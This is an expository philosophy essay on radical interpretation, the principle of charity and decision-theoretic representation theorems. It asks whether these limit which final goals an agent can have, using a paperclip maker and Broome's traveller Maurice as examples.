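# Radical interpretation, charity and the ascription of bizarre preferences

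## Working out what an agent wants from what it does

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, wants and means from facts that can be stated without mentioning any of these things. Philosophers took it up in the 1960s and 1970s as a question about language. It grew into a question about minds in general, about what makes an agent have one set of desires and not another. Interpretationism is the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it assigns. Its defenders usually add that a good interpretation makes the agent out to be broadly reasonable, or at least intelligible to human beings. If they are right, there may be limits to what an agent can want. Such limits would bear on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent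 it is.

### One agent, two accounts

Suppose an agent makes paperclips all day. We could explain this by saying that it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, or that it wants money and believes that paperclips sell.

Both accounts explain the behaviour by pairing a belief, which represents how things are, with a desire, which favours things being one way rather than another. On the money account, the agent wants paperclips only instrumentally, as a means to something else, and would stop wanting them if they stopped selling. It probably wants the money instrumentally too, for food and comfort. On the paperclip account, the agent wants paperclips for their own sake, as a final goal. A final preference for as many paperclips as possible is a standard example of a bizarre preference, one that humans can see no point in.

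Decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice, makes the comparison exact. An agent prefers one option to another when it would choose the first if it had to pick. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers more strongly, and the expected utility of an option a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent takes each outcome o to be if it chooses a:

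EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Suppose a day's work yields 1,000 paperclips. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips made, working scores 1,000 and a day off scores 0. If its utility is dollars earned, and it believes it has a 90 per cent chance of selling the batch for $50 and a 10 per cent chance of selling nothing, working scores 0.9 × 50 = 45 and a day off scores 0. The agent goes to work under either utility function.

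More behaviour would help to separate the two accounts, but it may not settle which is right. A choice is evidence about a belief and a desire taken together, so an interpreter can often keep one by changing the other. Suppose a neighbour who dislikes the noise offers the agent $100 to leave the press idle for a day. The agent should accept if the money account is right and refuse if the paperclip account is right. If it accepts, however, a defender of the paperclip account can reply that the agent expects to buy more than 1,000 paperclips with the $100. If it refuses, a defender of the money account can reply that the agent does not trust the neighbour to pay.

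The numbers in a utility function need not exist inside the agent. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, compares them to the numbers on a temperature scale, which represent how hot things are relative to each other but aren't part of the heat. If one overall state of mind normally causes more coffee-seeking than another, we represent it, other things equal, with a utility function that assigns a higher number to having coffee. We choose the zero and the unit of the scale.

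Preferences are coherent when they conform to the axioms of a decision theory. The best-known axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers paperclips to staples, and staples to pins, to prefer paperclips to pins. Transitivity restricts only how preferences relate to each other, so an agent can satisfy it whether or not paperclips are worth wanting.

### Lewis's problem and where it came from

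David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the problem its most general form. He imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and nothing else about him. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and what depends causally on what. The task is to work out from them what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

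P contains only what Lewis calls raw behaviour. It includes the fact that Karl's fingers follow a certain path and exert a certain force, but not that he signs a cheque, because signing a cheque involves an intention. Likewise, "it makes paperclips" already hints at a purpose, so an interpreter of the paperclip maker strictly starts from wire bending in a press.

Lewis's question about Karl's attitudes is "how do the facts determine these facts?" He writes that the knower who has all of P and reasons without error is only a way of dramatizing this question, not a method for psychologists. He presupposes that the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes, to the extent that anything does. On this view, two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they want, and where the physical facts don't settle what Karl wants, it is indeterminate. Lewis connects P to Karl's attitudes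 through constraints drawn from the common-sense theory of persons. One of these is charity, the principle that an interpreter should make the agent largely right or reasonable by the interpreter's own lights.

Lewis took the name of the problem, and much of its shape, from a debate about translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces that debate to W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a translator among speakers of a wholly unknown language. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit". But "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" fits just as well every time the speaker assents to "Gavagai", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He thought the translator should still choose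 "rabbit", because conversation then goes more smoothly. He also held that if a translation gives the speaker too many silly opinions, the translator should suspect the translation first. Quine called this maxim the "principle of charity", a name he took from Neil Wilson, who had used it in 1959.

Quine's student Donald Davidson recast translation as interpretation. Davidson's interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true, and starts from behaviour that shows which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. The interpreter knows neither what the sentence means nor what she believes. She could mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is snowing and be wrong about the weather. Davidson used charity to fix the belief, so that the interpreter could work out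 the meaning. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) he pointed to analogies with decision theory. The problem resembles the paperclip case, with belief and meaning as the unknowns behind an utterance instead of belief and desire as the unknowns behind a choice.

An interpreter who maximizes the true beliefs she ascribes will sometimes credit people with truths they have had no chance to learn. Richard Grandy's *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) named the alternative the principle of humanity. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* explains that, under this principle, an interpreter ascribes the attitudes she supposes she would have had in the other person's circumstances. If the paperclip maker's only newspaper has said for years that prices are about to double, she should ascribe the false belief that they will. In practice the two principles are hard to tell apart. Lewis's version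 of charity also allows for misleading evidence, and Davidson came to describe charity as fitting our propositions to a person's words and attitudes so as to make "their speech and other behavior intelligible" (reproduced in Lander University, 2005).

According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. The paper treats Davidson's problem as part of a larger one. Lewis thought that Davidson's procedure gave too much weight to language as the way people show their beliefs. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of his behaviour, including speech, and then the meanings of his sentences. This order is the only one available for an agent that bends wire and never speaks, because there are no sentences for it to hold true.

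### Charity as evidence and charity as constitution

There are quite different reasons to think that interpreters ought to be charitable, and whether charity has any bearing on which goals are possible depends on which reason one accepts.

On an evidential reading, charity is a method for finding out what someone wants. Most people want food, company and money, and hardly anyone wants paperclips for their own sake, so an interpreter who guesses "money" will usually be right. A detective reasons in the same way when she assumes that a burglar was after the silver. The burglar's motive does not depend on her assumption, and if he had a stranger motive, her assumption would be false but still reasonable. Charity of this kind can give an interpreter reason to consider a bizarre goal improbable and to require a great deal of evidence before ascribing it, but the agent may have that goal all the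 same.

On a constitutive reading, charity is part of what makes it true that an agent wants one thing rather than another. Lewis (1983) holds in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that to desire fame is to be such that the best scheme for interpreting one's kind assigns one that desire. There is no further fact about what the agent wants that the best scheme could get wrong. So if charity rules out every scheme on which an agent has paperclips as its final goal, no agent has that goal, however many paperclips it makes. Charity could make a goal impossible to have only if it is read this way.

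Lewis bases his case for the constitutive reading on where our concepts of belief and desire come from. He argues that we all share these concepts, and that a common theory of how people work implicitly defines them, roughly as a scientific theory defines the terms it introduces. Something counts as a system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to that theory. A state that conformed to none of it would therefore not be a desire at all, even a strange one.

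Davidson and Daniel Dennett reached a similar position in a different way. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes to both the thesis that an agent believes something if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would ascribe that belief, and that we can know this a priori. Byrne denies that this thesis tells us what constitutes a belief, because it leaves the interpreter's own beliefs unexplained. He also denies that Lewis holds it, because Lewis is asking what the physical facts determine and doesn't need an interpreter. This difference matters for the theory of mind, but much less here. If the thesis is extended to desire, it implies that the best interpretation is true, as Lewis's view does, so again nobody has a goal that no ideal interpreter would ever ascribe.

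Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that if three people with different evidence and different intrinsic desires each interpret the same woman charitably, they will undoubtedly interpret her differently. This is awkward for the constitutive reading, on which charity helps determine what the woman wants. Its defenders must either say whose charity counts or accept that what she wants is to that extent indeterminate. The evidential reading avoids this problem, since on that reading at most one of the interpreters is right.

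The constitutive reading does not imply that every odd desire is impossible. Lewis asks for conformity only "more or less", and Elliott stresses that the common-sense theory, as Lewis understood it, credits people with only a modicum of rationality. Lewis also lets individuals depart from the pattern of their kind. In his example, a certain hardware state of a mass-produced calculator counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Lewis holds that a defective unit in that state still has the number in its register, even though the state no longer has its usual effects there. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maker whose kind generally wants money might want money too, even if the best interpretation of it in isolation would be that it wants paperclips. So some goals may be impossible on the constitutive reading, but whether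 a particular goal is impossible depends on how much charity demands and on the agent's kind.

### Three claims about possible goals

People who say that an agent could want anything at all may mean any of three things, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

- Every utility function satisfies the axioms of decision theory.
- Every utility function could be some agent's.
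- Every pattern of goal-directed behaviour is one that somebody could build a system to produce.

The claim about axioms needs little more than arithmetic. Suppose options are ranked by expected utility, using any assignment of numbers to outcomes that keeps the expectations finite. The ranking is complete because any two scores can be compared. It is transitive because if a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a scores at least as high as c. If a and b are each replaced with a lottery that gives the original option with probability p and some third option c otherwise, the score of a becomes p · EU(a) + (1 − p) · EU(c) and the score of b changes in the same way, so their order stays the same for any p above zero. None of these steps depends on what the outcomes are, so they work equally well for a function that counts paperclips and one that counts only paperclips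 made on Tuesdays.

Arithmetic can't settle whether every utility function could be some agent's, because the question is about having desires. One can represent a stone rolling downhill as maximizing a utility function that rises as its altitude falls, but the stone wants nothing. Representation theorems in decision theory show that preferences meeting certain axioms can be represented by probabilities and utilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg for the point that such a theorem does not by itself show that the agent has those degrees of belief and desire. That conclusion requires the further premise that decision theory is constitutive of the attitudes. Some economists do without this premise and speak of agents only as if they had utilities, but an interpretationist can't, because she wants to know what the agent really wants. Constitutive charity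 threatens the claim that every utility function could be some agent's, since it implies that a utility function might satisfy every axiom and still belong to no possible agent.

Charity does not affect the claim about building systems, because that claim concerns behaviour. Byrne discusses a case from Christopher Peacocke in which a computer on Mars controls a human body with no brain. The computer holds a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human being would do given any past history and current stimulation, so the body behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke concludes that the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable, and suggests that the computer's distance from the body would no longer sway us if the computer were shrunk and put inside the skull. If the list instead specified what a paperclip maximizer would do, Peacocke would deny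 that the body wants paperclips. A strict believer in constitutive charity might deny it too, or might credit the body with some more familiar desire and many strange beliefs, but the body would make the same number of paperclips whichever of them is right.

There might also be utility functions that an agent could have in principle, even though no physical system could do the calculations needed to pursue them well. Anyone testing the orthogonality thesis against the principle of charity therefore first needs to specify whether "goal" means something the agent wants or only a result that its behaviour reliably brings about.

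## Deciding which outcomes count as different

Before testing whether an agent's preferences are coherent, an interpreter must decide which outcomes count as different. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome comes up in more than one choice, and whether that happens depends on how finely the interpreter describes the outcomes.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest may take one of two pieces of fruit and must leave the other for his host. He takes a big apple rather than an orange, an orange rather than a small apple and, out of politeness, a small apple rather than a big one. If the outcomes are pieces of fruit, his preferences go in a circle. The circle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one counts as a different outcome from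 taking the big apple and leaving an orange. Most people would accept this distinction, since the guest cares about manners.

In other cases a finer description of the outcomes looks like an excuse. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most also preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. The usual verdict is that these people are inconsistent, because saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. Mamou points out that this follows only if the two phrases describe one outcome. Someone who cared about the difference between being saved and not dying would be consistent.

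Ordinarily, we would settle such cases by asking what the person cares about. A radical interpreter can't start there, because that is what she is trying to find out.

### Broome's traveller

The philosopher John Broome thinks this problem undermines a popular view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he starts from David Hume's claim that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. An extreme Humean accepts no rational limits on preferences. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational but holds that some combinations are, such as intransitive preferences, or a preference for the means to a worse result when one has no feelings about the means themselves. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) describes standard decision theory as a formal version of the moderate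 view.

Broome's example is a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between home and Rome he prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. But between mountaineering and home he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Turning down the mountains for Rome doesn't strike him as cowardly, only as cultured. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", we have:

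H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

Maurice seems to have violated transitivity, and yet he has a sensible explanation for each choice. The standard remedy is to split "home" in two. Let H(R) be staying at home having turned down Rome, and H(M) be staying at home having turned down mountaineering. His preferences are then:

H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M)

Maurice ranks staying at home first when it isn't cowardly and last when it is. These count as two different outcomes, so nothing appears twice in his ranking and his preferences aren't circular.

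Unfortunately, the same remedy can make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split Fiat as we split home, Herb's preferences become transitive, as Maurice's did. We could also split every option according to the alternative. Three options make three pairs and so six outcomes, each of which occurs in only one choice. Maurice then prefers H(R) to R(H), R(M) to M(R), and M(H) to H(M), where X(Y) means X when the alternative is Y. If we give the chosen outcome in each pair a utility of 1 and the rejected one a utility of 0, Maurice maximizes utility. He would have done so whichever options he had picked, and the same is true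 for any number of options.

Broome's argument, as Mamou and Filipović reconstruct it, runs as follows.

1. Maurice's preferences seem rational. A moderate Humean who wants to keep transitivity must therefore say that H(R) and H(M) are different outcomes.
2. If she may split outcomes without limit, she can remove any circle from anybody's preferences in the same way.
3. Transitivity then rules out no pattern of choices whatever.
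4. To give it some force, she has to limit the splitting. She can refuse to count two outcomes as different unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or she can count them as different but say that, unless they differ in such a way, rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.
5. Either limit implies that certain preferences are irrational however well they fit with the agent's others, which is what a Humean denies.
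6. She must therefore accept that any pattern of choices is rational, as the extreme Humean does, or stop being a Humean.

Broome treats the two limits in step 4 as essentially the same condition. To apply the second, suppose rationality requires Maurice to be indifferent between H(R) and H(M). He prefers mountaineering to H(M), H(R) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. With H(R) and H(M) ranked equally, these preferences are circular again, and he is irrational. If rationality allows him to care about cowardice, he is not. The argument requires only that transitivity constrains nobody's choices unless there are some differences that it is irrational to care about, so it does not depend on whether cowardice is one of them.

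Step 3 needs a qualification, which Broome himself makes. Once H(R) and H(M) are both on the list, transitivity does require Maurice to prefer H(R) to M, H(R) to H(M), and R to H(M). But nobody can offer him a choice between the two options in any of these pairs. If he is choosing between home and mountaineering, for example, staying at home means turning down mountaineering, so H(R) is not available. Broome calls such preferences non-practical, and calls a preference practical if the agent could face a choice between its two options. He claims only that transitivity places no limit on practical preferences, but that is still a serious problem for anyone trying to read an agent's mind from its behaviour.

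Susan Hurley had made a related argument in *Natural Reasons* (1989), but hers concerns what it takes to have preferences at all. An interpreter who finds an apparent inconsistency can always suppose that the agent draws a distinction between the options that her own description missed. If nothing limits these suppositions, no behaviour could show that an agent is inconsistent, or count against one ascription of preferences rather than another. Hurley concludes that preferences need limits on their eligible content, that is, on what they can be about, and that these limits draw on our sense of what could be a reason for someone. David Lewis has a similar worry about gerrymandered contents. Hurley's argument bears more directly on interpretationism than Broome's does, because it implies that an agent doesn't have an ineligible preference at all, whereas Broome's implies that an agent who has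 one is irrational.

### Replies to Broome

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory always assumes that the description of a choice includes everything that matters to the agent. Leonard Savage, who developed the standard version of the theory, required this. Maurice can say that home, Rome and mountaineering are a complete list, in which case he is irrational, or that he needs the longer list with two kinds of staying at home, in which case he is not, but he can't say both. Which list is right is a question for a separate theory of representation, outside the scope of both decision theory and moderate Humeanism. Mamou therefore rejects step 5, although he grants that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed within that separate theory.

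This may rescue decision theory, but it does little for an interpreter, who needs both theories. And if the separate theory lets the agent's own concerns decide, Herb also counts as rational, since he cares a great deal about what Fiat is compared with. Filipović gives a general reason to expect this. The same interests that lead an agent to rank an option high in one pairing and low in another will also lead the agent to regard the option as two different outcomes. If those interests determine both the rankings and which outcomes count as different, the test will hardly ever show that anyone is irrational.

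One might hope that a different decision theory would avoid the problem. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the objects of preference are propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then:

Des(H) = Des(H & not-C) · P(not-C | H) + Des(H & C) · P(C | H)

Home then has a single desirability however finely we divide it. Suppose that Maurice gives staying at home without cowardice a score of 10, Rome 8, mountaineering 4 and cowardly staying at home 0, and that he considers cowardice as likely as not if he stays at home. Home scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is below Rome and above mountaineering, the reverse of both his choices. According to Mamou, Maurice was evaluating something more specific than "home" in each choice, because he knows that staying at home won't be cowardly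 if the alternative is Rome but will be if the alternative is mountaineering. The theory constrains how the scores are related, but we still have to work out which proposition he was choosing.

An interpretationist can make more use of the agent's concerns than Mamou does, because her evidence includes all of the agent's dispositions and not only a few choices. If Maurice minds being a coward, it should show elsewhere. He should be happy to stay at home if a doctor forbids him to climb. He might pay a travel agent not to mention the mountains. If he does none of these things, the distinction between H(R) and H(M) explains only one awkward choice, and she has good reason to drop it. Agents can fail this test, but it presupposes some limit on redescription. Otherwise she could treat staying at home with a doctor's note as a further outcome, for which Maurice's earlier choices are no evidence.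 To learn anything from one situation about another, she has to treat some differences between them as irrelevant until she has evidence that they matter.

James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) uses the non-practical preferences as the test. We can't give Maurice a choice between H(R) and mountaineering, but he can imagine staying at home without cowardice and consider whether he would like that better. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he would not, or if he had never noticed that his choices went in a circle, he is irrational. Dreier can point out that expected utility theory already relies on preferences of this sort. Savage's theory ranks "constant acts", which would have the same result whatever the world was like, and hardly anyone ever gets to choose one.

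Whether it makes sense to speak of non-practical preferences depends on what a preference is. If preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it when both are on offer, Maurice has no preference between H(R) and mountaineering. But Broome (2023), in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, summarizes a later paper of his own that identifies a core notion of preference as a kind of comparative desire. Maurice could easily have a preference between the two in that sense.

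Behaviour can also provide indirect evidence. Suppose a friend lets Maurice decide whether to face a choice between home and Rome or one between home and the mountains. Maurice knows that he would stay at home in the first case and go climbing in the second. By picking the first, he would reveal, more or less, that he prefers H(R) to M. A critic could object that picking the first is also a cowardly way to avoid the mountains, so the friend has tested something else. That is possible, but the critic then needs some evidence that Maurice sees it that way.

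Mamou argues that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as reasonable as his, but she would not prefer H(R) to mountaineering. This shows only that in her case we should split Rome rather than home, and then ask whether she prefers a trip to Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates this amendment and objects that agents would then have to check a great many imaginary preferences before they could call themselves rational. This is a reasonable objection to a rule for deliberating, but a much weaker one to a method for interpreting someone, since the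 interpreter does the checking.

Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb can pass the test too if he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, and there is no reason why he shouldn't. So the test excludes agents who lack the matching preferences, but it doesn't exclude any pattern of choices by itself. It is not clear that this is a defect. Herb seems irrational largely because Filipović tells us that he only wants a higher return, which doesn't depend on what he turned down. A moderate Humean can criticize him for choosing badly by the standard of his own end, without any requirement of indifference. If Herb instead didn't care about money and just couldn't bear to own Fiat shares when he might have had Volkswagen, he would be very odd but not obviously inconsistent.

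Decision theorists often use a money pump to try to show what is wrong with circular preferences. Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. A dealer charges him $1 to swap it for a trip to Rome, another $1 to swap Rome for a holiday at home, and then offers him the mountains again for a third dollar. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays and ends up with his original ticket, $3 poorer. Broome calls this unfair because the dealer's last offer turned a pleasant holiday at home into a cowardly one, much as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the dealer used no trick or private information, and that if an argument from exploitation applies to any case, it must apply to this one. Whoever is right, the pump works only if we count outcomes as the dealer does, as tickets that people can exchange, so we can't use it to decide how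 to count them.

Filipović would count outcomes as the dealer does. He proposes that two outcomes differ only if the agent could end up with one or the other regardless of what else was on offer. Outcomes can still differ in their history, since, as Dreier notes, $100 that someone stole is not the same as $100 that someone gave him. But an outcome can't be split according to which option the agent rejected. Maurice's preferences then really are intransitive, and Filipović concludes that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality. An interpreter who followed Filipović could credit Maurice with reasonable preferences but not with a utility function over home, Rome and mountaineering, because numbers can't rank three things in a circle.

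Others look to psychology for the limits. Mamou discusses a proposal by Philip Pettit, who thinks that people care about outcomes because of their properties, and that ordinary psychology tells us which properties matter to them. People care about cowardice, boredom and manners, but rarely about the bare fact that the other option was a Volkswagen. Mamou finds the appeal to ordinary psychology unsupported, but it fits Lewis's approach, which uses a common-sense theory of persons. It also weakens Broome's step 4. Transitivity requires some limit on which outcomes count as different, but an interpreter can base that limit on what agents of a certain kind do care about, without holding that it would be irrational to care about anything else. However, limits drawn from human psychology may not hold for agents that are not human.

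### How much the argument excludes

Even if none of these replies works, Broome's argument shows only that some differences can't be used to distinguish outcomes, not which ones. We can restore the force of transitivity in choices between pairs by requiring agents to be indifferent to what they have turned down. This requirement would be harsh on Maurice and on Sen's polite guest, but a paperclip maximizer would easily meet it. It prefers 1,001 paperclips to 1,000, and 1,000 to 999, whatever it has turned down. Its preferences are transitive on the coarsest description that mentions paperclips, so we don't need to distinguish outcomes any more finely to make them transitive.

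Other strange preferences are at greater risk of being ruled out. An interpreter usually sees an agent's choices one after another, so she could also remove a circle in the agent's preferences by counting outcomes on different dates as different. If Maurice chooses home over Rome on Monday, Rome over the mountains on Tuesday and the mountains over home on Wednesday, we could say that home on Monday and home on Wednesday are different outcomes. If dates always counted, transitivity would never apply to choices made on different days. We might respond by banning preferences that depend on a mere date, but this would exclude an agent that values only paperclips made on Tuesdays. We could instead presume that an agent's preferences stay the same from day to day unless there is evidence that they don't, which would allow even the Tuesday agent if its choices are regular enough.

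To exclude the plain paperclip maximizer, we would need a further premise, that it is not rational to care about the number of paperclips for its own sake. Broome's wider theory might supply one. According to Filipović, Broome ties the question of which differences matter to whether they affect how good an outcome is, and extra paperclips that nobody uses presumably don't. But then the theory of goodness, not transitivity, would exclude the maximizer. The theory is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had just refused to climb one. To know whether this makes staying at home worse, we would already have to know whether it is reasonable for him to mind. According to a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez also objects that decision theory can't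 guide action if it is about which outcomes are better rather than what people prefer. Interpretation faces a similar difficulty, since what an agent does depends on how good the outcomes seem to it, and it may be wrong about that.

Even with the further premise, we would have shown only that a final preference for paperclips is irrational, and people often have irrational preferences. To conclude that no agent could have this one, and so to threaten the orthogonality thesis, we would also need a strong form of constitutive charity. Hurley's argument would not need to show that the preference is irrational, because ineligible preferences are ones that nobody has. It would still have to show that "more paperclips" is ineligible, which seems much harder than showing it for "Fiat, but only when the alternative is Volkswagen". Anyone can count paperclips, and an interpreter who ascribes a preference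 for more of them makes definite predictions about what the agent will do next.

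## Solving for beliefs and desires from choices

Once an interpreter has decided which outcomes to count as different, she needs to work out how strongly the agent desires each one and how likely the agent thinks it is. The paperclip maker's choices were evidence about both at once, because expected utility multiplies strength of desire by probability, and many different pairs of numbers have the same product.

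Suppose Karl turns down a scarf and takes a sealed box that may contain a watch. Let the scarf have a utility of 3 and an empty box a utility of 0. If Karl thinks the watch is in the box with probability p, then:

EU(box) = p · u(watch) + (1 − p) · 0 = p · u(watch)

Karl may be fairly confident that the watch is in the box and moderately keen on it, with p = 0.8 and u(watch) = 5. Or he may doubt that it is there but want it twice as much, with p = 0.4 and u(watch) = 10. Either way, the box is worth 4 to him, which explains why he refused a sure 3. An interpreter who knew one of the two numbers could put a limit on the other, but she starts out knowing neither.

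### Ramsey's coin

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way around this problem in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He looked for a proposition whose probability we can learn from an agent's choices before we have measured any utilities. Suppose we know that Karl would rather have the watch than nothing. We offer him a choice between two bets on a coin toss. In one he wins the watch if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and in the other heads and tails are reversed. If he doesn't mind which bet he gets, he must think heads and tails equally likely, since otherwise he would want the watch on the likelier side. This assumes that he doesn't care how the coin lands for its own sake, a condition Ramsey called ethical neutrality.

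We can use the coin to measure how much Karl values the watch. A coin flip for the watch or nothing is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to him on the first account and 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the second. So we offer him a choice between the coin flip and the scarf. He should take the scarf if the first account is right and the coin flip if the second is. By varying the prizes until he is indifferent, we can place every outcome on a scale, with only its zero and unit left for us to choose.

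Utilities then give us probabilities. Suppose Karl is indifferent between having b for certain and a bet that pays a if some proposition q is true and c if it is false. Then:

p(q) = (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c))

For example, if the watch is worth 10 to Karl and the least he would accept for the box is a sure 4, he thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the watch is in the box.

Ramsey's result is a representation theorem. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, states the general form it shares with a later theorem by Savage: if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, only one system of beliefs and desires would produce those preferences in someone who maximizes expected utility. (Systems that differ only in the zero and unit of utility count as one.) This seems to be what an interpretationist needs. An interpreter can apply the theorem after settling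 how to count outcomes, since a watch won on heads has to be the same prize as a watch won on tails.

Davidson nevertheless thought that he couldn't use Ramsey's method. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, Ramsey's interpreter has to describe the bets to the agent in words that the agent understands, but a radical interpreter doesn't yet know which of Karl's words means "heads".

### Davidson and preferences between sentences

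Davidson turned instead to Jeffrey's decision theory, which doesn't require anyone to offer bets. The mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1966. Davidson replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences of the agent's own language. His interpreter takes pairs of sentences that she can't yet understand and finds out which one Karl would rather have true.

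To apply the theorem, she also needs to know how the sentences are logically related, such as which ones negate which others. Davidson's plan was to look for a word or construction that means "not both X and Y", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. All the other truth-functional connectives, such as "and" and "or", can be defined with it. For example, "not both X and X" means "not X".

Karl's preferences help identify which expression is the Sheffer stroke. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, is an average of the desirabilities of X and not-X, and by convention it is 0. So if Karl takes both X and not-X to be possible, and X would be good news, not-X must be bad news. The Sheffer stroke applied to X and X means not-X, so an expression that gives good news when applied this way cannot be the Sheffer stroke.

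Once the interpreter has the logical structure, she uses the theorem to derive Karl's degrees of belief in his sentences. She brings in charity only after that, to work out what the sentences mean. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are puzzled about how she could get even the initial data, since Karl might pick a sentence because he believes it and not because he wants it to be true. Even if she can tell the difference, Jeffrey's theory has a further problem, which Jeffrey knew about. Preferences between propositions fix only the product of probability and utility, not each factor separately.

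An example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that sentence X in fact means "The parcel will come today", and that Karl's preferences fit a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1.5 for X, and a probability of 0.6 and a utility of −1 for not-X. We then multiply each probability by 1 + 0.5U, where U is the sentence's utility, and divide each utility by the same factor.

| | Probability | Utility | Product |
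|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| not-X, original | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| X, transformed | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| not-X, transformed | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |

On the original numbers, Karl doubts that the parcel will come and would be delighted if it did. On the transformed numbers, he expects it to come and would be badly disappointed if it didn't.

The trick works for all of Karl's sentences at once. The new probability of a sentence is P + 0.5PU. In Jeffrey's theory the products PU add up as probabilities do, so the new probabilities add up too, and they still total 1 because the tautology has a utility of 0. The new utility, U/(1 + 0.5U), rises with U as long as every original utility is above −2. Karl's ranking of the sentences therefore stays the same, and we could not tell from his choices between them which set of numbers is right.

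This is awkward for Davidson, because his interpreter needs to know which sentences Karl holds true. If holding a sentence true means giving it a probability above 0.5, Karl holds not-X true on the original numbers and X true on the transformed ones. An interpreter who wants to interpret Karl's beliefs as true will start from opposite data in the two cases. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that this will happen for some sentences for any threshold below 1.

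The probability of a sentence shifts by 0.5PU, which is close to zero if Karl thinks the sentence almost certainly false or has no strong feelings about it. The problem is worse for sentences he cares about, which is why Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example combines the weather with something that people care about. They compare "It will snow in London in December and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen. Someone might think one of these more likely than the other, but her preferences don't determine which.

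There would be no problem if Karl's utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, because 1 + cU would then be negative somewhere for any nonzero c, ruling out any transformation of this kind. But people's desires are probably not like this. Unbounded utilities also lead to puzzles such as the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with only finite prizes has an infinite expected value. And it would be strange if only people with unlimited desires could have definite beliefs.

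This kind of indeterminacy matters fairly little, however, for identifying an agent's final goals. The transformation changes how likely the agent thinks things are and how much it cares about them, but not how it ranks possible worlds. If an agent prefers worlds with more paperclips under one set of numbers, it prefers them under all the others.

### The trilemma and Elliott's reply

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpretationists ask too much of any theorem that might close the gap. It must apply to every agent with beliefs and desires, including muddled ones, since interpretationists think that satisfying its axioms is part of having beliefs and desires. It must start from facts that an interpreter could get from the physical facts about Karl. And it must deliver only the correct interpretation. They claim that every existing theorem has at least one of three problems, which they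 call underdetermination, inapplicability and inaccessibility.

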